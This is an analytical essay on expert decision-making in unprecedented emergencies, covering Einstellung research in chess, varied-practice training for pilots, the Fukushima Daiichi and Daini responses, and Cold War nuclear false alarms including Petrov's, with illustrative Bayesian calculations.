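In ordinary buildings, the learned rule always leads to the same choice as comparing expected values, so an observer could not tell whether the commander was following a rule or working out the consequences. The choices differ only in the new building, and only when the risk is between 0.2 and 2 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, the commander stays, even though staying has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for withdrawing.

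Experience is unlikely to correct this mistake quickly. If the risk of collapse is 1 per cent, the building will stand 99 times out of 100, and each time the commander will seem to have been right.

A commander who knows the reason for the rule can adjust it. The threshold for withdrawing is a probability of collapse equal to the loss from withdrawing divided by the loss from a collapse, which is 1/50 (2 per cent) in the ordinary building and 1/500 (0.2 per cent) in the new one. If withdrawing from an ordinary building means abandoning people inside, and the loss is therefore ten times as great, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and a commander who leaves at 2 per cent leaves too soon.

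But the formula does not help a commander who does not know about the tank. *Adaptive Expertise in Undergraduate Pharmacy Education* counts recognising that a problem is not routine as part of true expertise, and in this case that recognition may be the harder part.

The commander may compare each building with remembered ones rather than apply a learned rule. The commander could make the same mistake either way, because all the remembered buildings were ordinary. In *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, Neal, Godley and colleagues ran three experiments on how much trainees rely on rules and how much on remembered examples.

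### Whether experts adapt less well than novices

Some researchers worry that expertise makes people inflexible. Erik Dane used the term cognitive entrenchment for when a person's mental picture of how a field works has become very stable. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), he argued that entrenchment also depends on people's surroundings and where they direct their attention, so experts can avoid it.

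In the best-known study, from 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under changed rules. The experts had more trouble than the novices when the deep structure of the game changed, but less when its appearance changed. Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* describes a similar result from 1991, in which expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a new tax rule they had just read, which disallowed some standard deductions.

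Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge players are not experts. The objection is fair if the question is how experts behave within their own field. But an unprecedented emergency may resemble a game whose rules have changed, so the bridge experiment is still relevant here.

The experts had more skill to lose when the game changed, and their performance fell further than the novices', but they still outperformed them. In an emergency, who performs best after the change matters more than who has lost the most skill.

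Bilalić and colleagues also discuss a 2000 study of firefighters by Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner. Experts on bushfires reversed their forecasts of where the fire would go when the researchers put the same problem in a different context. One senior expert solved the problem that had confused all the others. Forecasting a bushfire is closer to an emergency than playing bridge is, and the study shows that experts can have the knowledge they need but fail to use it in some contexts.

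### How a familiar solution blocks a better one

The Einstellung effect (from the German for a mental set or attitude) occurs when a familiar solution stops someone from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After solving five puzzles by one long method, more than 80 per cent of people used it again on puzzles that also had a short solution. When they reached a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not practised the long method.

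Those people had learned their habit within minutes. To test real experts, Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position with two ways to win: a "smothered mate", which is a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and a less familiar sequence that took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

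| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Masters | 4 | 2 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 1 of 8 |
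| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0 of 8 |

All the candidate masters were able to find the short win, but none found it while the familiar solution was also available. In that condition, they did no better than average players who saw the position without the familiar solution. Across the skill levels, the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill.

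Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed to find it searched about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eyes of another group of candidate masters. These players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one, and they spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter one.

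The effect also continued when the familiar win was no longer possible. Players who had first seen the position with both wins then took 78 seconds to find the short one, compared with 37 seconds for a similar group who had never seen the first position.

This is the most direct evidence that someone can sincerely believe they are considering alternatives when they are not, and it is a reason to doubt experts who say after an accident that they kept an open mind. However, settling for a five-move win does a chess player no harm. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) confirmed the bias in attention but also tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. Experts therefore seem to reject a familiar solution when they can see that it is bad.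 The operators at Three Mile Island did not see this, because they thought that cutting the flow of water was protecting the plant.

### Why the strongest players resisted

All six grandmasters found the short win, in a median of 7 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that becoming more expert is the way to avoid inflexibility. Two further experiments gave broadly similar results. On four tactical problems, grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for masters and 35 per cent for candidate masters.

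But even strong players can miss the short win. The statistical model that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the first experiment gives an average grandmaster only a 64 per cent chance of finding it, so six successes out of six may have been partly luck.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters were more flexible or simply knew more. Bilalić and colleagues think the grandmasters had seen the less familiar pattern often enough to recall it within seconds. If so, their advantage came from a large stock of past cases, and it may not help in an emergency without precedent.

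The last experiment is more informative because all 12 players specialised in the same line of play. They first saw a position in which a standard plan worked, then one in which a misplaced bishop ruled it out. In the third position, the bishop was still misplaced, but another change made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found that it worked, and none of the seven other players did. Most players thought of the plan but rejected it. The successful ones were also dissatisfied with their other options, so they re-examined the plan more closely. This looks more like reasoning about why a method works. However, superior knowledge also helped them judge the position, and only 12 people took part.

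### Practising with variety

If experts learn rules that fit only their training, trainers could vary it. Medical Xpress (2011) describes a study in which firefighter trainees repeated a drill in a six-storey building with one room per floor, and later drilled in a two-storey building with several rooms per floor. Most live-fire training uses only a few scenarios, which raised the concern that lessons from one building might not transfer to the other.

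Landman and colleagues tested varied practice in 2018 with 20 airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised 14 short runs with either a failed engine or a faulty rudder. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated nearly identical runs. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the order of the runs and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure. Before each new pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

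All the pilots then took off from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each fault separately, but not with both together, and they had not practised landing with either one.

An aircraft with one weak engine tends to turn and roll towards that side. The pilot can counter this with the controls, but they become less effective as the aircraft slows. Adding power from the good engine can then make the roll worse. Three of the pilots with predictable practice made the roll worse in this way.

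| Result in the new emergency | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to identify the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |
| Average power from the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% of maximum | 56% of maximum |

The difference in landings was very large for half an hour of practice. Neither difference in diagnosis time was statistically significant, and only 12 of the 20 pilots correctly named the rudder fault. Varied practice therefore seems to have helped pilots manage the aircraft more than it helped them name the fault. Pilots who had varied practice also rated the events as easier to understand.

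The experiment also tested the pilots with a faulty airspeed indicator, a surprise unrelated to what they had practised, and the two groups did about equally well. Landman and colleagues included this test to check that the groups were comparable, but the result also suggests that varied practice taught the pilots about uneven thrust rather than how to handle surprises in general. Varied practice had much the same limit for the Marine lieutenants who met a different trap in each ambush.

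The varied group also had less information in advance, so it is unclear whether this or the variety helped. Assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots into the predictable group to balance experience. Three pilots in the varied group briefly lost control during practice and may have learned from it, but the difference in landings remained significant without them. The test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

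Stories can add variety more cheaply than simulators. In *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006) gave 59 experienced firefighters case studies based on real incidents. One group read about commanders whose errors had severe consequences, and the other read about the same incidents managed without error. The results gave some support to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from their successes. The commander with the 2 per cent threshold, for example, could learn what the rule depends on from a story about the burst tank, but not from one that only confirmed the rule.

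### Measuring adaptive expertise apart from success

If researchers call people adaptive experts only because they coped with a new situation, adaptive expertise cannot explain why they coped. To avoid this circularity, researchers need to measure adaptive expertise before the emergency.

There is not yet a good way to measure adaptive expertise. In *Measuring adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in (becoming) healthcare professionals*, Hissink, Pelgrim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 instruments and found no agreed definition behind them. They suggest using "adaptive expertise" for a person's qualities, such as flexibility, and "adaptive performance" for what the person visibly does at work. This separates cause from result in theory, but 12 of the 19 instruments rely on self-ratings, which are a poor measure if chess masters cannot tell whether they are considering alternatives.

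People may not judge their colleagues much better. Bilalić and colleagues asked 12 strong players to predict how others would do on the first chess problem. The players guessed that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the short win, but none did.

The idea of adaptive expertise has also grown broader. *Adaptive Expertise of College English Teachers in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, includes deep understanding, flexible thinking, emotional resilience and motivation to keep learning among its components. A professional with all of these would probably do well at almost anything, so a high score would not show which of them helped in a new situation.

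Researchers can measure chess players in advance by their ratings from past games. In the first experiment, each extra 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the short win by 3.67. But the rating measures ordinary chess skill. If ordinary skill predicts flexibility this well, researchers may not need a separate kind of expertise to explain it, at least in chess. This supports the objection by Ward and others.

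Landman and colleagues assigned the type of practice before the test, so their result does not depend on any definition of adaptive expertise. But they did not show that understanding caused the result, because pilots rated their understanding only after the test, when they knew how they had done. A stronger study would ask pilots before the test why adding power can make a roll worse, and see whether their answers predicted who landed safely, after allowing for flying skill. Before sending fire commanders into the building with the tank, researchers could ask them what would change the 2 per cent threshold.

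## Improvising without instruments or procedures at Fukushima

Procedures for a nuclear accident generally assume that operators have electricity and can read their instruments. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power and instruments at much of Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant 12 kilometres to the south, lost most of its cooling but kept its instruments. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned both plants. Masao Yoshida managed Daiichi and Naohiro Masuda managed Daini, and each had to find new ways to cool reactors that had shut down but were still producing heat. Three reactors at Daiichi melted down, while all four at Daini were in cold shutdown, a safe and stable state, by the morning of 15 March.

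The emergency was unprecedented for the operators in Daiichi's control rooms, who had never imagined that a tsunami could reach their buildings (Funabashi, 2021, *Meltdown*). INPO (2012), an American nuclear industry body, found that neither TEPCO nor the wider industry had procedures for such extreme conditions. But the emergency was foreseeable. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site, and managers, including Yoshida, had put the matter off for further study.

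Much of what is known about Yoshida's reasoning comes from 13 interviews he gave to a government inquiry between July and November 2011. They are one man's memories, months after the event, of decisions he knew others would judge. The government released the interviews in 2014, after his death. The Irish Times' *‘Fukushima-Gate’ tapes deepen dispute over nuclear legacy* describes how two Japanese newspapers drew very different conclusions from them.

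### The condenser at Unit 1

The larger of the first two waves reached Daiichi at about 3:35 p.m. and flooded generators and electrical panels. Units 1 and 2 lost their batteries too, so their control panels went dark.

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed and flowed back by gravity. The operators had been opening and closing a valve to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and had last closed it just before the power failed. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* explains that the loss of battery power also made isolation valves close, and calls this a dangerous way to fail in this situation. The operators could not see any of this on their panels.

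At first Yoshida's team allowed for the worst. The government Investigation Committee's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* records that at about 4:36 p.m. TEPCO judged that it might already be impossible to get water into Units 1 and 2, and reported a nuclear emergency. A water gauge at Unit 1 had also worked for a few minutes and shown the level falling. At about 5:15 p.m. engineers used those readings to predict that the water would drop to the top of the fuel in an hour. The prediction was very close to TEPCO's later estimate of about 6:10 p.m., but nobody reorganised the response around it.

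The emergency centre came to believe that the condenser was working. Workers had seen some steam coming from its outlet, but none of the operators on shift had put the condenser to real use before that day, so they did not know how much steam to expect. At 6:18 p.m. a few indicator lights came back on and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon faded. Fearing that the tank had run dry, they closed one of the valves again at 6:25 p.m. Yoshida did not learn of this. When staff inspected the condenser months later, the tank on that side was still 65 per cent full, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012).

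At 9:19 p.m. staff powered the water gauge from batteries, but its reading misled everyone. It showed the water level 20 centimetres above the fuel. The gauge compared the water in the reactor with a column of water outside it, and heat had probably boiled some of that column away, which made the reactor look fuller than it was. Yoshida changed his mind only at about 11:50 p.m., when another gauge, powered by a small generator, showed very high pressure in the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor.

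This was a fixation error, because the team had evidence against its belief, first a forecast and later rising radiation. But correcting the error earlier might not have saved the fuel. By the time of the forecast, the team had only about an hour to restart the condenser, and the fire engines they eventually used could not have forced water into a reactor at full pressure.

### Venting, and an explosion nobody expected

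Soon after midnight Yoshida ordered his staff to prepare to vent Unit 1. Venting steam would keep the containment from bursting but would also release radioactive material, and staff estimated the dose that people nearby might receive. The instructions were for valves with power, so engineers studied drawings to find out which ones a person could open by hand. The first team to enter the building that morning opened its valve, but the second turned back because the radiation was too high. Workers opened the remaining valve in the afternoon with a portable air compressor, and the pressure fell at about 2:30 p.m.

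At 3:36 p.m. the reactor building exploded. The overheated fuel had produced hydrogen, which had leaked out of the containment and collected under the roof. Engineers knew that hydrogen could burn, but they had filled the containment with nitrogen to prevent that, and nobody at the plant foresaw an explosion outside it. They had thought carefully about the consequences of venting and of not venting, but had missed the outcome that most disrupted their work. The blast damaged cables that crews had prepared for restoring power.

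TEPCO learned from the earlier explosion, but it was still bringing in equipment to prevent another when the Unit 3 building blew up at 11:01 a.m. on 14 March.

### Seawater and an order to stop

At about 5:12 p.m. on the first day, less than two hours after the power failed, Yoshida had asked his teams to look into using fire engines to cool the reactors. The plant kept the engines to fight fires, and its emergency plan made no team responsible for using them on a reactor. The first fresh water went into Unit 1 at about 4 a.m. the next day.

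By noon on 12 March fresh water was running short, and Yoshida ordered preparations to inject seawater. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* (2011) records that the company's president approved. Seawater could permanently ruin the reactor, and critics have accused TEPCO of hesitating for that reason. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater Which Would Lead to the Decommissioning* (2011) states that there was no other conceivable choice once the fresh water had run out. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Yoshida's noon order supports its account.

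Seawater pumping began at 7:04 p.m., after crews had replaced hoses damaged in the explosion. Soon afterwards a senior TEPCO executive told Yoshida to stop because the prime minister's office had not yet approved. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had reportedly urged the executive to find out whether seawater could restart the nuclear chain reaction, but Kan denied ever telling TEPCO to halt (Japan Times, 2014). Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to keep going no matter what he heard next. He then loudly ordered a halt so that headquarters, which was listening over a video link, would hear it.

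Yoshida testified that he could not accept an order to stop the injection without being told for how long. Given what he knew, his reasoning about the consequences was sound. Seawater was already in the reactor, so stopping would not have saved the equipment, and the fuel would have kept heating up. Salt water is also no more likely than fresh water to restart a chain reaction. Meanwhile, ministers were debating an injection that had already begun. In a May briefing published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2011), Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano told reporters that they had learned of the injection and its supposed suspension only long afterwards.

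Yoshida's defiance may have done less to keep the accident from getting worse than is widely believed, because TEPCO later found that some of the water from the fire engines had leaked into other pipes before it reached the reactors. His decision was good either way, and judging it worse because of the leaks would be outcome bias.

He sometimes deferred to Tokyo. The Investigation Committee found that he had usually reached the same conclusion before advice from the prime minister's office arrived, but that on several occasions when they disagreed, he and headquarters gave way, including over whether to use fresh water at Unit 3.

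### Car batteries and the order of steps

A fire engine can pump water into a reactor only when the reactor's pressure is low. To lower it, operators open relief valves, which need electricity. At Unit 3 this led to a serious mistake.

Unit 3 had kept its batteries, and a pump driven by the reactor's steam was cooling it. By about 2 a.m. on 13 March, the steam pressure was too low for the pump to work properly. The operators believed a diesel fire pump was ready and saw that the status light for a relief valve was on. They planned to stop the steam-driven pump, open the valve and switch to the diesel pump. They stopped the steam-driven pump at 2:42 a.m., but the valve would not open, and they could not restart the pump they had stopped. The battery apparently had enough power for the light but not for the valve. Pressure in the reactor rose, and the diesel pump could not overcome it.

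Staff collected ten car batteries and wired them to the control panel, and the valve opened at about 9 a.m. Fire engines began pumping at 9:25, six hours and 43 minutes after the operators had shut down the steam-driven pump. Science Council of Japan (2017) examined that shutdown as one of the points where the accident might have gone differently. TEPCO's report suggests that the pump had already stopped delivering water, in which case turning it off did less harm than it seems. Even so, the operators could have tried the valve first, since their three-step plan depended on it and they could not undo the shutdown.

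At Unit 2, Yoshida planned further ahead. A steam-driven pump there ran without electrical control for almost 70 hours, and nobody knew how long it would last. Expecting it to fail, he ordered preparations for venting the reactor and injecting seawater while the pump was still running, and his staff completed both. Then the explosion at Unit 3 wrecked the fire engines and hoses, just as the water level in Unit 2 started to fall. Crews had a fire engine running again by about 3:30 p.m. and lowered the reactor's pressure from 6:02 p.m., but the engine ran out of fuel while high radiation kept them from staying beside it. The core began to melt that evening.

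### Masuda's whiteboards

At Daini, the tsunami flooded most of the buildings that passed the reactors' heat to the sea. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all their normal means of removing heat, while Unit 3 kept one cooling system. Steam-driven pumps could keep the fuel under water for the time being, but the containments would slowly heat up.

Masuda could not plan repairs until someone had inspected the damage, and aftershocks raised fears of another tsunami. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* (2021), which draws on interviews with him and two colleagues about a decade later, reports that he wrote the time and intensity of each aftershock on a whiteboard, where his staff could see that the gaps were getting longer. At 10 p.m., with a tsunami warning still in force, he sent out four teams of ten.

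Masuda's list on the board let people judge for themselves whether the danger was falling. It was a reasonable guide, because the rate of aftershocks typically falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake. At 10 p.m., about seven hours after the earthquake, the rate would have been around a seventh of what it was after one hour. Waiting another seven hours would only have halved it, and would have delayed the repairs by seven hours. Masuda did not make this calculation, and a low rate does not rule out one large aftershock.

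*Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response* (Kawamura and Narabayashi, 2021) reconstructs the response from the plant's records and from testimony on which several people agreed. Kawamura works for TEPCO. The paper doesn't mention the aftershock list, and it attributes the timing of the inspection to the need to set up a tsunami watch and a way to call the teams back. It describes other whiteboards, which showed the state of the power, pumps and water at each reactor, and a forecast of when each containment would reach its maximum working pressure. Daini's staff were therefore projecting consequences hour by hour, which they could do because their gauges worked.

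The inspection took until 5 a.m. Each damaged reactor had two main cooling systems, A and B. The teams found that B needed fewer new motors, so Masuda's staff chose to repair B. Motors came by military aircraft and by truck. TEPCO's employees could not unload them from the truck because contractors had always done such work, so the few contractors still on site had to help.

About 200 people laid some 9 kilometres of cable by hand. According to the interviews, the cable weighed 5 kilograms a metre, which comes to about 45 tonnes. Masuda (2014) reports in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response* that the work took one day and would normally take 20 people more than a month.

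According to the interviews, Masuda refused to let his teams draw power from Unit 3, in case they overloaded the one cooling system that still worked, and sent them to a waste-processing building 800 metres away. But both his own slides and Kawamura and Narabayashi list Unit 3's surviving electrical panels among the power sources the crews used. He may have limited the load or relented later.

Masuda is also often credited with switching the crews' priority from Unit 2 to Unit 1 when pressure in Unit 1 began to rise faster. Neither record mentions this switch, though it would fit the forecasts on the whiteboard. The records show that Unit 1 regained cooling at 1:24 a.m. on 14 March, and the interviews describe it as the least stable reactor, about two hours from having to vent.

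### Working steps when information is missing

Both managers had to restore information before they could do much else. Events at Daiichi also showed that a restored reading needs to be checked against an independent source. The water gauge at Unit 1 was falsely reassuring for two and a half hours, until the containment pressure contradicted it.

Where they can, people should also take reversible actions first and keep the old method going until the new one works. At Daini's Unit 1, for example, operators lowered the reactor's pressure gradually and started the low-pressure pumps at midnight, but kept using the steam-driven pump intermittently until 4:58 a.m. They then sprayed water into the containment to slow the rise in pressure, partly through a system built for controlling flammable gas. They had a vent ready by 6:30 p.m. on 12 March but did not open it, because they could not have recaptured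 the steam. Kawamura and Narabayashi describe this as steadily increasing the number of substitutes for whatever was working at the time.

Masuda put the most emphasis on sharing uncertainty. His slides advise leaders to attend to what is known and what is not, and to tell staff whether the situation is getting better or worse. At Daiichi, a note marking the condenser "not confirmed" might have prompted someone to ask the control room about the valves.

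Someone has to revise the plan as results come in. Daini's staff did this, but Kawamura and Narabayashi found that they did it ad hoc, because the emergency organisation had twelve teams reporting to one manager and no team in charge of the overall plan. Daiichi had the same structure, and the weakness was evident there. Kawamura and Narabayashi recommend a separate planning team, as American fire services have.

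These steps are hypotheses drawn from one success and one failure, and the people who succeeded wrote most of the account. The operations manager believed that his and Masuda's background in plant design had helped them judge how to work around a lost function. That sounds like adaptive expertise, though the evidence is his own account, given after the workarounds had succeeded.

### Why the two plants are not a fair test

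In *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency*, Kobayashi (2026) calls Daini a victory for information sharing and logistics, and Daiichi a defeat of logistics. But the two managers started from different positions. The best comparison may be within Daiichi, where Yoshida was also responsible for Units 5 and 6.

| | Daiichi Units 1–3 | Daiichi Units 5–6 | Daini Units 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
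| Manager | Yoshida | Yoshida | Masuda |
| Before the earthquake | Running | Shut down for inspection | Running |
| Power after the tsunami | Batteries at Unit 3 only | One diesel generator at Unit 6, which also supplied Unit 5 | One outside line |
| Depth of water around the main buildings | Up to 5.5 metres | Up to 1.5 metres | Deep mainly near the shore and beside Unit 1 |
| Result | Three meltdowns | Cold shutdown | Cold shutdown |

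Yoshida's organisation also brought Units 5 and 6, which had some power, to cold shutdown. That makes it hard to attribute the meltdowns to him. It does not prove that he would have saved Daini, because Units 5 and 6 were easier to cool. Their fuel had been out of use for weeks or months and gave off much less heat. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, compared four plants on that coast and concluded that the key difference was whether a plant had kept some source of power for cooling.

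Power also affected how well people could think. Masuda's staff had working gauges, so they could forecast pressures and correct a bad forecast an hour later. They could also work outdoors without the radiation and explosions that kept driving Yoshida's crews back. Good decisions probably mattered at Daini, where staff finished repairing Unit 1 with about two hours to spare, but the two plants differed in too many other ways to tell how much.

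## Doubting the alarm in Cold War nuclear warnings

At Fukushima, a faulty gauge made a failing reactor look safe. Several times during the Cold War, officers faced the opposite problem, when a warning system or a frightening situation suggested a nuclear attack that was not happening. They had trained for such an attack but never experienced one, and a wrong response could have helped to start a war. The best-known of these officers are remembered for holding back, which can look much like freezing to an observer.

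### What Petrov had to do

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a secret centre south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes it reported several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was an engineer who had written the instructions for the technical staff and was standing in for a friend that night, according to an interview by Libak (2004).

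Petrov's job was to assess the alarm, and he could not launch anything. He reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported through the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the computer had apparently already sent the alarm up this chain, so Petrov's superiors mainly needed to know whether to believe it. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but nobody could see a rocket's bright trail in the satellite picture, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

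BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) states that Petrov decided not to report the launches but telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. This contradicts the popular story that he disobeyed orders by keeping quiet. If he broke a rule, it was the one requiring him to base his decision on the computer's readings.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana were in line when the siren sounded, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight straight into the sensors. They call this a guess, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

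### His reasons, and how his account varied

Petrov's main reason was the number of missiles. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he remembered thinking that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles", as Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) quotes him. He also gave other reasons in various interviews:

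- The system had entered service only nine months earlier, and he did not fully trust it.
- The satellite picture showed no trail.
- The United States had no missile defence, so attacking would have cost it perhaps half its population.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, which seemed too good to be true.

Physics Today adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence of a false alarm, because he decided in less than five minutes and the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at about 30 minutes for the satellites and at most 15 for the radars, which could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon.

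Other details changed from one interview to another. Petrov told Libak that he seized the telephone and that his superior, who could also see the alarm, told him to take it easy and do his job. He told the BBC that he had only to reach for the phone but "couldn't move". In a 1999 Washington Post interview, quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he described 15 seconds of shock. Most accounts give five launches, but the Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reports one launch followed by five more. Petrov told Libak he had been convinced that the Americans were not suicidal, but he told the BBC that he had never been sure and put the odds at 50-50.

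Stanislav Petrov's accounts agree on the main points. He thought the attack was too small to be real, and he reported a false alarm. But he first spoke publicly years after the event, and his accounts differ on how sure he was and what he did first, so they don't show whether his reasons led him to the decision or whether he acted on what he called "a funny feeling in my gut" and found the reasons afterwards.

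### Petrov's problem in numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For an alarm, it is:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given". Nobody knows the true figures for that night, so these are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000, the system would detect 90 per cent of attacks, and it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm if there was no attack. The chance that an alarm meant a real attack was then

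(0.9 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) = 0.083, or about 8 per cent.

Over ten million such nights, an attack would occur on 1,000 of them, and the system would detect 900 of those attacks. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 9,999,000 nights, so only 900 of the 10,899 alarms would be real.

Suppose that only 2 per cent of real attacks would show as few as five missiles, while practically all false alarms would. That leaves 18 real attacks and still about 9,999 false alarms, so the chance of an attack falls to about 0.2 per cent.

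| Change to the invented figures | Chance of attack, given the alarm | Chance of attack, given an alarm with only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Attack that night: 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1.8% |
| False alarm: 1 in 100 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| False alarm: 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 15% |
| System detects only half of attacks | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% of real attacks would show so few missiles | 8.3% | 1.8% |

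The detection rate has little effect on the result, which depends far more on how likely an attack was beforehand and how often the system failed. Petrov's doubts about a new system were therefore highly relevant. The 2 per cent is the most questionable figure. The computer reported launches one at a time, so even a massive attack might have appeared as only a few missiles in its opening minutes. If the true figure was 20 per cent and the chance of an attack that tense autumn was 1 in 1,000, the result rises to 15 per cent.

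Petrov's own estimate of 50-50 does not fit these figures well. To reach it with the other figures unchanged, he would have had to believe before the siren that the chance of an attack that night was about 1 in 19. He more probably meant that he didn't know whether the attack was real.

The right report also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Under the first set of figures, confirming the attack has the higher expected value only if dismissing a real attack is more than about 556 times as bad as confirming a false alarm (9,999 ÷ 18). Without the clue of the five missiles, the threshold is about 11 times.

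### How close the alarm came to causing a war

Podvig argues that a launch was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov said. Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In response to a warning, leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If so, dismissing a real attack would have lost them some warning time but not the ability to strike back.

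Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was more pessimistic. In an interview quoted in *Skepticism*, a web page about the incident, he described the Soviet system in 1983 as nervous, prone to mistakes and ready to retaliate very quickly. Both he and Podvig could be partly right, because Podvig's argument is based on how the system worked and Blair's on the leaders' state of mind.

Earlier false alarms support Podvig's view. In January 1978 a radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran a training programme without telling its superiors, and a false warning of a Chinese attack reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody began the procedure for retaliation. However, relations with the United States were worse in 1983, and few Soviet documents about such incidents are available.

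Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have confirmed the attack. Podvig describes an incident that casts some doubt on this belief. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake, so scepticism may have been fairly common among Soviet officers, though ignoring a mistaken order is easier than dismissing an attack shown on a screen.

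### False alarms at NORAD

Staff mostly dealt with the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking other sensors, so the incidents produced no famous hero. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD checked its early-warning radars, which showed no attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

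The tape simulated the kind of massive attack that officers expected, so Petrov's argument about five missiles would not have helped. An independent check still works in such a case. If the radars would miss only 5 per cent of real attacks, and they have detected nothing after enough time to do so, the probability of a real attack in the invented example falls from 8 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

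On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. The number of incoming missiles on the screens jumped from 2 to 0 to 200. This made operators suspicious, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records. The fault recurred three days later. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that some bomber crews started their engines, although the alarm did not lead to a conference call to assess the threat, as the 3 June alarm had.

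President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to call him about a missile attack when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, dates this to November 1979. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British institute Chatham House, dates it to June 1980. That report says an aide first told Brzezinski that 220 missiles were coming, then 2,200, and finally that no other warning system had detected them.

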